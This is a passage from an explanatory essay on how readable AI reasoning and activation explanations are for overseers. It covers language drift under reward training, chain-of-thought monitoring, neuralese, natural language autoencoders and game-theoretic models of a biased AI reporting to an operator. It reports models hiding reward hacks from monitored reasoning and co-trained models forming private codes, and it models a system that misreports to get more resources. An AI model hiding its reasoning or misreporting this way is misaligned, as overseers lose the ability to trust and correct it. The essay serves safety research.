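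where π₀ is the model before this training, π is the model now, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s. The penalty counts all movement alike, whether or not it matters to a reader. Suppose the system that reports on computing jobs used to describe a running job as "running" half the time and "in progress" the other half, and now always writes "in progress". With jobs running 90 per cent of the time, this harmless change costs 0.9 × ln 2 ≈ 0.62. Suppose instead that it starts to swap "failed" and "awaiting approval", a mistake the starting model made one time in a hundred. Those two states come up 4 per cent of the time between them, so the swap costs 0.04 × ln 100 ≈ 0.18. The dangerous change is the cheaper one.

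Lazaridou and colleagues compared this penalty with reranking, in which a captioning model with fixed weights proposes 20 sentences about the target scene and a second component learns from the reward which one to send. The most successful version estimates how likely a listener is to pick the right scene after each sentence, much like the pragmatic speaker in the rational speech act model. The table shows success rates on pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

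| Speaker | Partner it trained with | People |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code, no English | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Reward, no penalty | 82% | 62% |
| Reward, with penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Reranking | 83% | 86% |

The penalty prevented most of the structural damage, but people still understood the penalised speaker less well than the captioning model it started from. Reranking was the only method in the table that used the reward to make messages clearer to people. It works only if the fixed model proposes a suitable message. Lazaridou and colleagues expect this condition to fail with a more general language model, whose sentences may have little to do with the task.

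### Fluent, true and still misleading

Lazaridou and colleagues then ruled out structural and semantic drift by allowing the speaker only to choose from up to five captions that people had written for the target scene. Every message was therefore good English and true. They varied how much of the two agents could change during training.

| Parts that the reward could change | Trained partner | People |
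|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also how the speaker processed images | 92% | 90% |
| Also how the listener processed images | 96% | 88% |

As the two agents gained more freedom to adapt to each other, the partner's success rate rose while people's fell by four percentage points. The drop is small, but harder scenes can't explain it, because they would have lowered the partner's success rate too.

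The choice of caption had itself become a signal. Choosing one of five captions can convey up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, and the listener needs only one bit to choose between two scenes. "Mike has a hat" could therefore mean that Mike's hat is yellow, or that the target is the darker picture, if both agents had come to use it that way. Lazaridou and colleagues offer both as possible readings but don't establish which one the agents used.

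Only a reader who had not trained with the speaker could reveal this, because inspecting the messages would have shown nothing wrong with any of them. Lazaridou and colleagues found that a listener trained once on well-chosen human captions and then frozen could partly substitute for such a reader. Its success predicted people's success, and three of four speakers did better with people after training with it instead of with a listener that learned alongside them. But one of those speakers reached 93 per cent with the frozen listener and only 86 per cent with people, so a speaker can also adapt to the peculiarities of a listener that never changes.

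### A model as its own reader

These experiments used small networks and two separate agents. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought and then uses it to answer, so one network fills both roles. Reward for the final answer trains both roles together, so the model is its own co-trained partner and the overseer is an outside reader.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI developers and safety organisations, explains why the text should still be informative. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a word or piece of a word. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes something down and reads it again. Any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps must therefore pass through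 the text.

From this they derive the "externalised reasoning property". For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default understand what it writes. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second depends on patterns of language use that the model learned from human writing. They accept that a model could in principle use words with completely different meanings.

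On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity rather than a necessity, and consider it a less robust basis for monitoring. Such reasoning has still been useful to monitor. Models that cheat on a task have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and a program that reads the reasoning can flag this before anyone has worked out what the code does.

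Korbak and colleagues are concerned about drift because developers have changed how they train models. Earlier models learned almost entirely from text that people had written or judged. Reasoning models are also trained heavily with rewards for correct answers, and no person reads the text to decide those rewards. Korbak and colleagues cite the drift experiments of 2020 as a reason to expect that more of this training could make reasoning less legible.

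### Strange words in reasoning text

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model used words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "craft" in its chain of thought in ways that ordinary English doesn't explain.

The words might be shorthand, in which case each has a fairly stable meaning and someone who had read enough examples could write a glossary. They might instead be an artefact of training. If "vantage" happened to occur in reasoning that led to rewarded answers, training could have reinforced it along with the steps that helped, much as early chance choices become conventions in Skyrms's models. Or the words might have a function but no meaning, for example if they mark the point where the model turns from planning to writing its answer.

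One test that Korbak and colleagues recommend for reasoning text in general would help to distinguish these possibilities. A researcher alters the text, lets the model continue and checks whether the answer changes. If deleting "vantage" makes no difference, the word is probably an artefact. If deleting it makes the answer worse and an ordinary synonym restores it, the word is more likely to be shorthand. If no synonym works, the word may have a function that a glossary can't capture. The result could differ between uses of the same word.

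Guesses about such words are also harder to check than the translation of "punk". Lee and colleagues had both the French original and the correct German to compare it with. A person who concludes that "illusions" means deception can usually test this only against the surrounding reasoning, which may contain other words in private senses. A monitor that took "illusions" at face value might raise a false alarm about deception, and would miss real deception if the model used another word for it.

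### OpenAI's study of what reduces monitorability

Reasoning text can also become less useful to an overseer when the model writes down less of its reasoning, even if every word keeps its ordinary meaning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a team of OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) studied how the way developers build a model affects its monitorability. Monitorability is the degree to which an overseer can identify particular aspects of what a model does, such as whether an action will cause harm.

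They used two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like, called controllability. These correspond roughly to necessity and propensity. A model that can solve a problem silently doesn't need to write out its reasoning, and a model that can control its reasoning text could depart from its usual habit of thinking aloud.

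In pretraining, the first stage of development, a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. The OpenAI team found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can both increase controllability. The team calls these imperfect proxies but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

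The finding about reinforcement learning complicates OpenAI's more reassuring report from March 2026 that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined quickly with more training after pretraining and with more time to think. The two results are compatible if the effect of this later training depends on what it rewards. Models also differ in ways that their size and release date don't explain. According to Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning text better than any model current in autumn 2026, and nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

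The perplexity finding may be harder for developers to act on, since the aim of pretraining is to predict text better. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and silent ability are strongly correlated, and argues that every leading laboratory should publish the relationship for its own models.

Neither proxy measures whether words keep their ordinary meanings. A model could score well on both while using "vantage" in a way no reader can follow, or it could write flawless English that leaves out most of its reasoning.

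### Training the text itself

Experience so far suggests that trying to correct this drift by rewarding good reasoning text directly, as Lee and colleagues rewarded good English, can make the text look better while it becomes less informative. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small run in which the reward took the chain of thought into account. Signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how work is scored) rose by 26 per cent in the solutions, while words associated with it became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its hacks at about the same rate.

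Those figures affect how much an overseer can conclude from reasoning that mentions no hack. Suppose 10 per cent of runs involve a hack, and a monitor catches every hack that the text mentions and never raises a false alarm. If the text omits hacks at the first rate, about 1.2 per cent of the runs that pass the monitor are hacks. At the second rate, 3.9 per cent are. The increase comes entirely from omissions, because the monitor is equally accurate in both cases and the text contains no false statement it could have caught.

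Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead use the kind of mutual-information reward that reduced cheating in Anwar and colleagues' experiments. It needs no monitor or labelled examples, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular reader. They tested it on models whose reasoning had been degraded in earlier training by compression, by penalties for what a monitor could detect, or by further training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three cases. In models with undamaged reasoning, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict from the text.

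This reward addresses omission better than drift. A chain of thought that used "punk" for "child" throughout could receive as much reward as one in plain English. Keeping the vocabulary ordinary requires another measure, such as a penalty for diverging from the starting model or regular tests with outside readers.

### Reasoning outside text

A change of architecture could weaken the other half of the externalised reasoning property, which is the model's need to write anything down. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop in which the model keeps a journal of its intermediate thoughts. People can also read this journal, as can weaker models that they trust more.

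A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends its activations through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next word. This increases its depth, the number of steps it can take in sequence without using the text. "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning that stays in activations, in a form people can't reliably read. With enough depth, a model might do most of its reasoning this way. The overseer could then be unable to follow that reasoning even if every word in the text kept its ordinary meaning.

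On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. According to the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the use of recurrent depth might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" if the report was accurate.

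OpenAI's public reply addressed only part of the report. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023 that could do little in a single step. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treated the architecture as a rumour and questioned whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning. In December, draganover still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

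In Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor and says it takes this very seriously. The cause remains uncertain. Looping could be responsible, but OpenAI's November study suggests that better pretraining would also make models harder to monitor, even without looping.

Pachocki's figure is evidence that Astra can't do unlimited reasoning without writing. If Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, long chains of steps must still pass through the text. But depth limits the number of steps, and a better-trained model may accomplish more in each. A direct test of Astra's performance with no chain of thought would therefore be a better measure of how much it can do without writing than the comparison with GPT-4 is.

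### How much weight the text can bear

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 position paper, as did Greenblatt, so both sides of this dispute had signed the same warning. The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and use them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It also recommends that developers consider whether to proceed with a new architecture that would make reasoning unreadable, and document the decision if they release the model.

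There is still a case for relying on the text, within limits. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring the text as an additional layer of safety, without claiming that it is a complete record, and such a layer can be worth having even if some misbehaviour gets through. A monitor that raises many false alarms may also be useful where it is easy to discard a suspicious answer and ask the model for another.

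One argument against relying on readable reasoning for safety is that readability was never a design goal. It is a by-product of an architecture and a training method that developers have commercial reasons to change. Hashim reports that some researchers want a norm that companies never trade monitorability for performance, so they regard any deliberate step away from readable reasoning, however small, as crossing a line. A small loss of readability may also be hard to notice without tests designed to find it, as the late discovery about Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests.

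An unconditional norm of preserving chains of thought exactly as they are would also rule out training the reasoning directly, and Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some ways of doing so could make models substantially safer. OpenAI's system card for Astra treats the model's underlying alignment as the main protection in a large release, and monitoring as an extra layer that provides visibility. This makes the loss of monitorability less serious only to the extent that developers can establish alignment by other means, and they have studied it partly by reading the chain of thought.

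Much of the disagreement depends on which harmful acts require long reasoning. If an attack takes extended planning and the model can only plan in text, that text will contain evidence a monitor could find. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the most serious risks, such as a model secretly copying itself to outside computers, but they leave the question open. They also expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models learn to do more in their activations. If a model can plan an act without writing the plan down, innocent reasoning text is weak evidence of safety, however well the overseer understands its words.

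## Why accurate reconstruction does not establish meaning

An overseer might follow a model's unwritten reasoning by translating its activations into words. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) attempt this with one model that describes an activation and another that rebuilds the activation from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), which announced the method, explains that the second model is needed because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. Anthropic instead counts a description as good if the second model can rebuild the activation accurately from it.

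An accurate reconstruction shows that the description contained a lot of information about the activation, but not that the description is true as a person would ordinarily read it.

### Training the two models

The method starts from a target model whose internal numbers stay fixed. Researchers run text through it and record its activation *h* at one layer, often about two thirds of the way up, and at one position in the text. A round trip then has four steps:

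1. The describing model, a full copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The activation *h* takes the place of one of the words in the prompt.
2. The describing model writes a short description *z*.
3. The rebuilding model, a copy of the target cut off after the layer that *h* came from, reads *z* inside another fixed prompt. It never sees *h* or the original text.
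4. A learned transformation turns the rebuilding model's internal state at the end of the prompt into a guess, ĥ.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train both models to reduce the average squared distance between the activation and the guess:

L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² ].

They scale every activation to length 1 first. Their reconstruction score is the share of variance explained,

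1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ],

where h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guesses the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the score would be 0.70.

The rebuilding model learns by ordinary regression, which moves each reconstruction closer to the true activation. The describing model learns from a reward that is higher when the reconstruction is closer. In the version for openly available models, training compares several descriptions of the same activation.

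Training was unstable when both models began as plain copies of the target. The describing model had never received an activation in place of a word and produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its summaries were informed guesses. The describing model learned to produce each summary from the corresponding activation, and the rebuilding model learned to do the reverse.

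After the warm start, the score was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Training for reconstruction raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

A penalty like the one Lazaridou and colleagues used against drift also discourages the describing model from leaving ordinary language. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that it keeps the model close to the writing style it had after the warm start.

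Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction objective does not require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. The readable English comes from the warm start and the penalty. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the score went up.

### The relabelling argument

Denamganaï proves that demanding a higher score can't close this gap between score and meaning. Let *A* be the describing model's rule from activations to texts, and *B* the rebuilding model's rule from texts to activations. A reconstruction score compares an activation *h* with B(A(h)), the activation rebuilt from its description. The text affects the score only through the activation that *B* produces from it.

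Now take a relabelling τ, a rule that replaces every text with another so that no two texts become the same. The describing model writes τ(*z*) wherever it would have written *z*, and the rebuilding model undoes τ before reading. Writing ∘ for "applied after", the new pair is A′ = τ ∘ A and B′ = B ∘ τ⁻¹. Then

B′ ∘ A′ = B ∘ τ⁻¹ ∘ τ ∘ A = B ∘ A.

The new pair rebuilds every activation exactly as the old pair did, so every score of this kind is unchanged.

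A person who reads the new descriptions at face value doesn't undo the relabelling τ, and so reads different claims. Denamganaï shows that this person does exactly as well as someone who reads the old descriptions with scrambled word meanings. If a reader's success depends at all on how they interpret words, some relabelling will change it. NLAs with identical scores can therefore differ in how much they inform a reader, and even the highest score doesn't guarantee that the reader learns anything.

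Suppose a model decides on requests for access to confidential files, and an overseer uses an NLA to learn each decision before the model announces it. Let τ swap "approved" and "refused" wherever they occur.

| Decision in the activation | Original description | Relabelled description | Activation that either pair rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | "Access approved" | "Access refused" | Approved |
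| Refused | "Access refused" | "Access approved" | Refused |

If the original descriptions were always right, an overseer who read the relabelled ones would be wrong about every decision. The operator whose card had two symbols swapped made the same mistake.

The proof covers any score that depends only on the round trip. It doesn't show how often training produces a misleading pair. Denamganaï notes that the score and the reader's success could still be correlated across the NLAs that developers actually train.

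### Does starting from English settle the convention?

However, developers don't pick an NLA at random from all the pairs with the same score. The warm start teaches both models to use English in roughly its ordinary sense. They would have to change together to abandon that usage, because the score would fall if the describing model began to write "refused" for approvals while its partner still read the word normally. The penalty also depends on the words themselves, so a relabelled pair would incur a larger penalty than the original. The full training objective therefore favours ordinary English, even though the reconstruction score doesn't.

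This makes a wholesale swap of common words unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions, or translating them into French, lowered the score only slightly, and that the loss did not grow during training. A code that depended on exact wording would probably have suffered more. (A swap of meanings that both models applied consistently might survive translation.)

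The reply is weaker for rare distinctions because a penalty of this kind is small when a swap affects only a few messages, as in the example of the status reports on computing jobs. The reply also assumes that training keeps whatever meaning the warm start supplied, and small experiments suggest that it may not.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) built toy NLAs for a model that read stories and marketplace scenes made from fill-in-the-blank templates. Dingeto knew what filled each blank and could therefore check every claim exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the describing and rebuilding models developed private codes, which were false claims that the rebuilding model still relied on. When Dingeto replaced the rebuilding model with one that had never seen these descriptions, the share of these false claims that affected the rebuilt activation fell from 53–89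 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims kept their effect.

One of the codes used a blank whose content the activation could not have held, because the target model had not yet processed that part of the text. The claim in that blank described nothing and only passed other information to the partner. The evidence from full-sized NLAs is mixed. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

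### A warm start made of false statements

In an experiment that Denamganaï cites, researchers also tested the role of the warm start by deliberately corrupting it. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code. One had an ordinary warm start. The other's warm start used statements Claude wrote that were related to the text but false, such as that a Latin American textile craft began in Portuguese fishing villages. Both NLAs then went through the same reconstruction training, and another Claude model judged their claims against the source text.

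| | Ordinary warm start | Implausible warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means true of the text, since nobody has an independent record of what the activation encodes. Reconstruction training made the two scores nearly equal, but plausibility still differed tenfold. The training also made the ordinary NLA less truthful than it was at the start.

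Training did remove useless text. When the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. Descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that never varies takes up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. A false statement that varies with the activation can help, so the reward doesn't train the describing model to drop it.

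Denamganaï points out that the implausible NLA was not a relabelling of the ordinary one, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the theorem directly. The ordinary NLA was also rarely right, though the implausible one was right even less often, almost never. Part of the implausible NLA's high score may have come from true content that survived the spoiling. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to make everything up, and the end of the passage matters a great deal for rebuilding the activation.

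Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and Anthropic's larger system did much better. In its NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of claims about the theme of a text were plausible, as were 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. Different models judged the claims in the two studies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Better reconstruction can't account for the gap, because the larger system explained less of the variance, 0.61 against 0.70.

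### Fluent descriptions with invented details

A confabulated description contains invented details that fit the theme of the text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a passage about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly conveyed that the passage was giving someone's real name, but it gave three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

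Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction test can't rule out false descriptions because it checks only whether a text identifies an activation. A shelf number identifies a book without describing it, and a false description can likewise identify an activation. "Tracy Ellzell" is the wrong name, but if the describing model tends to produce such names for similar passages, the rebuilding model can learn to reconstruct the activation from them.

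The rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly flat during training, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect training to reduce confabulation. When they deleted individual claims, losing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one, and losing a false claim hurt more if it was related to the text. These differences held on average but were too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

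Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation increased. Their combined index of unsupported claims and writing faults had a correlation of between 0.78 and 0.96 with the reconstruction score during training. Yet the descriptions also became more useful. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released, between 76 and 93 per cent of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source, but an AI judge that read only the description could still pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time.

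It is less clear which words carry the information. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA. Only about 2 per cent of the alterations made a noticeable difference to the rebuilt activation. The test misses many real effects, so the true share is probably higher, but Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the description.

*fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* (2026) reports a test on Qwen 3.6-27B in which replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description with others of the same type lowered the variance explained by 0.22. Rewriting the description's topics and style lowered it by only 0.07. About 90 per cent of the specific details were already false before the replacement.

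Both findings can be true if each detail matters little on its own but the details together indicate what kind of text the model was reading. For example, a false mention of Redmond, where Microsoft has its headquarters, could still help the rebuilding model recover an activation from a text about software.

Some details may be wrong because the activation doesn't contain the right ones. Dingeto found that simple classifiers could recover specific facts from the Qwen activations only about a third as accurately as the gist. The warm start may make this worse. Claude wrote its summaries with the whole passage in view and often quoted from it, so the describing model learned to supply quotations even when the activation held too little information to get them right.

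Anthropic reads descriptions for their themes and seeks independent confirmation before fully trusting them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring positions in the text, because such claims are more often true. Both practices help in judging facts about the text, but nobody has shown that they work equally well for claims about what a model intends.

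### Changing the reward, the reader or the model

*fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* adds a fact check to the reward, which measures the share of names, numbers and other specific details in the description that also occur in the source text. After 800 further training steps, this share rose from 12 to 42 per cent, while the variance explained stayed at about 0.42. The model therefore had not needed false details to reach that score. However, the check counts only exact matches, and a describing model could improve its result by mentioning only details that are easy to get right.

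In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a system reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions about the reconstructed text. Training never changes the second model, so it can't adapt to a private code. Across six kinds of text, the method recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the gist and up to 9 points more of the details than the best alternative.

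Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims with extensions, some of which give the NLA information from several layers and positions instead of one. They also tracked how well NLAs performed during training on tasks such as detecting a fabrication. Every measure improved early, but some later got worse. Developers who train until the reconstruction score stops rising could therefore end up with a less useful tool.

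Dingeto changes the target model rather than the NLA. During training, small added predictors must read chosen facts from the target's activations, which keeps those facts easy to recover. In the toy setting, new NLAs for such a model stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44 per cent of the context words in the NLA's descriptions were correct, compared with 6 per cent without the added predictors. The method covers only facts that developers select in advance, and they must build it into the target's training.

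### Modelling every activation that fits

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the demand for a single guess. If *h* and a guess *u* both have length 1, then

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 h·u,

where h·u is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose a description fits several activations, and let μ be their average. The best guess points in the direction of μ, and its expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖. The reward therefore depends only on the average of the activations that fit, however they are spread around it.

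Imagine that an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down.

| Description | Activations that fit | Their average | Lowest expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left, right, up, down | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Left, right | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right" | Right | (1, 0) | 0 |

The description "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities (one bit of information), but it scores no higher than an empty description.

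Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards this kind of partial information by modelling the whole distribution of activations that fit a description. The rebuilding model receives the description together with a noisy version of the activation,

x = a h + b ε, with a² + b² = 1,

where ε is random noise. Its task is to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation points right, but the noisy version lies midway between right and up. Without a description, the best estimate is close to (½, ½), which has a squared error of ½. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the estimate moves to the right and the error nearly disappears.

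The describing model's reward adds up the error over many noise levels:

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, z)‖² dλ.

Here ε̂ is the rebuilding model's estimate of the noise, and λ is the log signal-to-noise ratio, which runs from −8 to 8. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the description, R is a lower bound on log p(*h* | *z*), the log-probability the rebuilding model assigns to the actual activation given the description. In the example with four directions, R is about ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher for "horizontal" than for an empty description, which matches the one bit of information that "horizontal" conveys.

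Lek and colleagues compared the two methods on three models. The accuracy column shows how often an AI judge could identify properties of the source text, such as its topic or language, from the description alone.

| Target model | Training | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Accuracy on source properties | Writing faults per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 79.7% | 1.63 |
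| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 84.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 77.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA produced fewer false claims on all three models with little or no loss of usefulness, although predictions of the target model's behaviour got slightly worse on two of them. Most of the benefit came from preventing the increase in confabulation that standard training causes. Even on Gemma, where it did best, about three claims in five lacked support. AI judges did all the scoring, and Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the setups make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone. Their theory also doesn't explain why claims became more truthful, since the new reward still favours informative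 text over true text.

The relabelling argument also applies to Flow-NLA. If the describing model writes τ(*z*) instead of *z*, and the rebuilding model undoes τ before it removes the noise, every reward stays the same. A richer measure of reconstruction therefore can't distinguish "approved" from "refused" any better than a simple one. The fact check in *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* and the fixed reader that Zhao and colleagues use can distinguish them, because each compares the words with something outside the two models.

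In both cases, the outside standard is the source text. Denamganaï proves that when the text already settles a question, a description of an activation contains no more information about the answer than the text does. An overseer who has the text therefore has little need for an NLA to answer such questions. The NLA would be most valuable for questions that the text leaves open, such as whether the model suspects that it is being tested, but the overseer has no passage to check those descriptions against.

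## When the speaker's interests differ from the overseer's

The failures described so far can all occur between a sender and a reader who want the same thing. Now suppose that an AI system and its overseer share a language, that every message arrives intact and that the system knows the truth. The overseer may still learn little if the system does better when the overseer is misinformed. (Here, a system "wants" an outcome if it chooses messages that bring it about.)

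Economists call communication cheap talk when messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff and nobody can check them. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a cheap-talk speaker whose interests differ from the listener's reports, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

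### A speaker who wants slightly more

Suppose a computing job needs a share θ of a cluster of machines, and every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The AI system knows θ and sends a message. The operator doesn't know θ and allocates a share *a*. Their losses are

operator: (a − θ)², system: (a − θ − b)².

The number *b* is the system's bias. With *b* = 0.05, the system wants every job to get five percentage points more of the cluster than it needs.

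The operator can't rely on exact figures from this system. If the operator believed them, the system would report 0.55 for a job that needs 0.50. If the operator subtracted 0.05 from every report, the system would report 0.60 for the same job.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the system only reveals which interval θ lies in, and the intervals have boundaries 0 = θ₀ < θ₁ < … < θ_N = 1. The operator's best response is to allocate the midpoint of the reported interval. When θ falls exactly on a boundary θₙ, the system must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, or it would misreport jobs just to one side. Its preferred allocation, θₙ + *b*, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints:

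θₙ + b = ½ [ (θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2 ].

This rearranges to

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b,

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest has length ℓ, then *N* intervals fill the range when Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. With *b* = 0.05 this quantity is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the system can send at most three informative messages. The lowest interval has length 0.4 / 3 ≈ 0.133.

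| Share the job needs | Message | Operator allocates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | "Small" | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | "Medium" | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | "Large" | 0.733 |

The message "small" is the most precise because the system has the least reason to send it falsely. "Large" covers more than half of all jobs.

The operator's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 without a message. The messages convey only about 1.4 bits, although a noiseless channel could carry θ to any number of decimal places. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message is informative because even two intervals don't fit.

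As in Lewis's signalling game, there is always an equilibrium in which the messages are worthless, because sending random messages and ignoring them are best responses to each other. This is true even when *b* = 0, so shared interests make honest communication possible but don't guarantee it. According to Wolitzky's MIT *Lecture 4* (2024), Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to focus on the most informative equilibrium. Both sides prefer it here, because the system's average loss in every equilibrium is the operator's plus *b*².

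The system's lack of credibility therefore increases its own loss. If it could commit to reporting θ exactly, its average loss would fall from about 0.018 to 0.0025.

### Committing to a rule for what to reveal

In Bayesian persuasion, the speaker commits to a rule for turning states into signals before learning the state, and the receiver knows the rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to rule correctly. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

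Of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge then considers each implicated defendant equally likely to be guilty or innocent and, since the model resolves ties in the prosecutor's favour, convicts all 60. She is right about 70 of the 100 defendants, the same number she would get right by acquitting everyone without an investigation. Only the prosecutor benefits from the information, even though the judge understands what he is doing.

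Without commitment, the prosecutor would declare every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore him and acquit them all. Commitment raises the conviction rate from zero to 60 per cent but doesn't help the judge. Bringing the parties' interests closer together allows more informative messages in Crawford and Sobel's model, but Kamenica and Gentzkow find that under persuasion it can reduce communication.

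Once its training ends, an AI system resembles a committed speaker in that its rule for choosing messages is fixed. An overseer can estimate that rule by comparing the system's past reports with what later turned out to be true. But the theory also requires that the speaker be unable to distort or hide a result after seeing it, and the system must follow the same rule when nobody is testing it.

### How much a misaligned adviser can help

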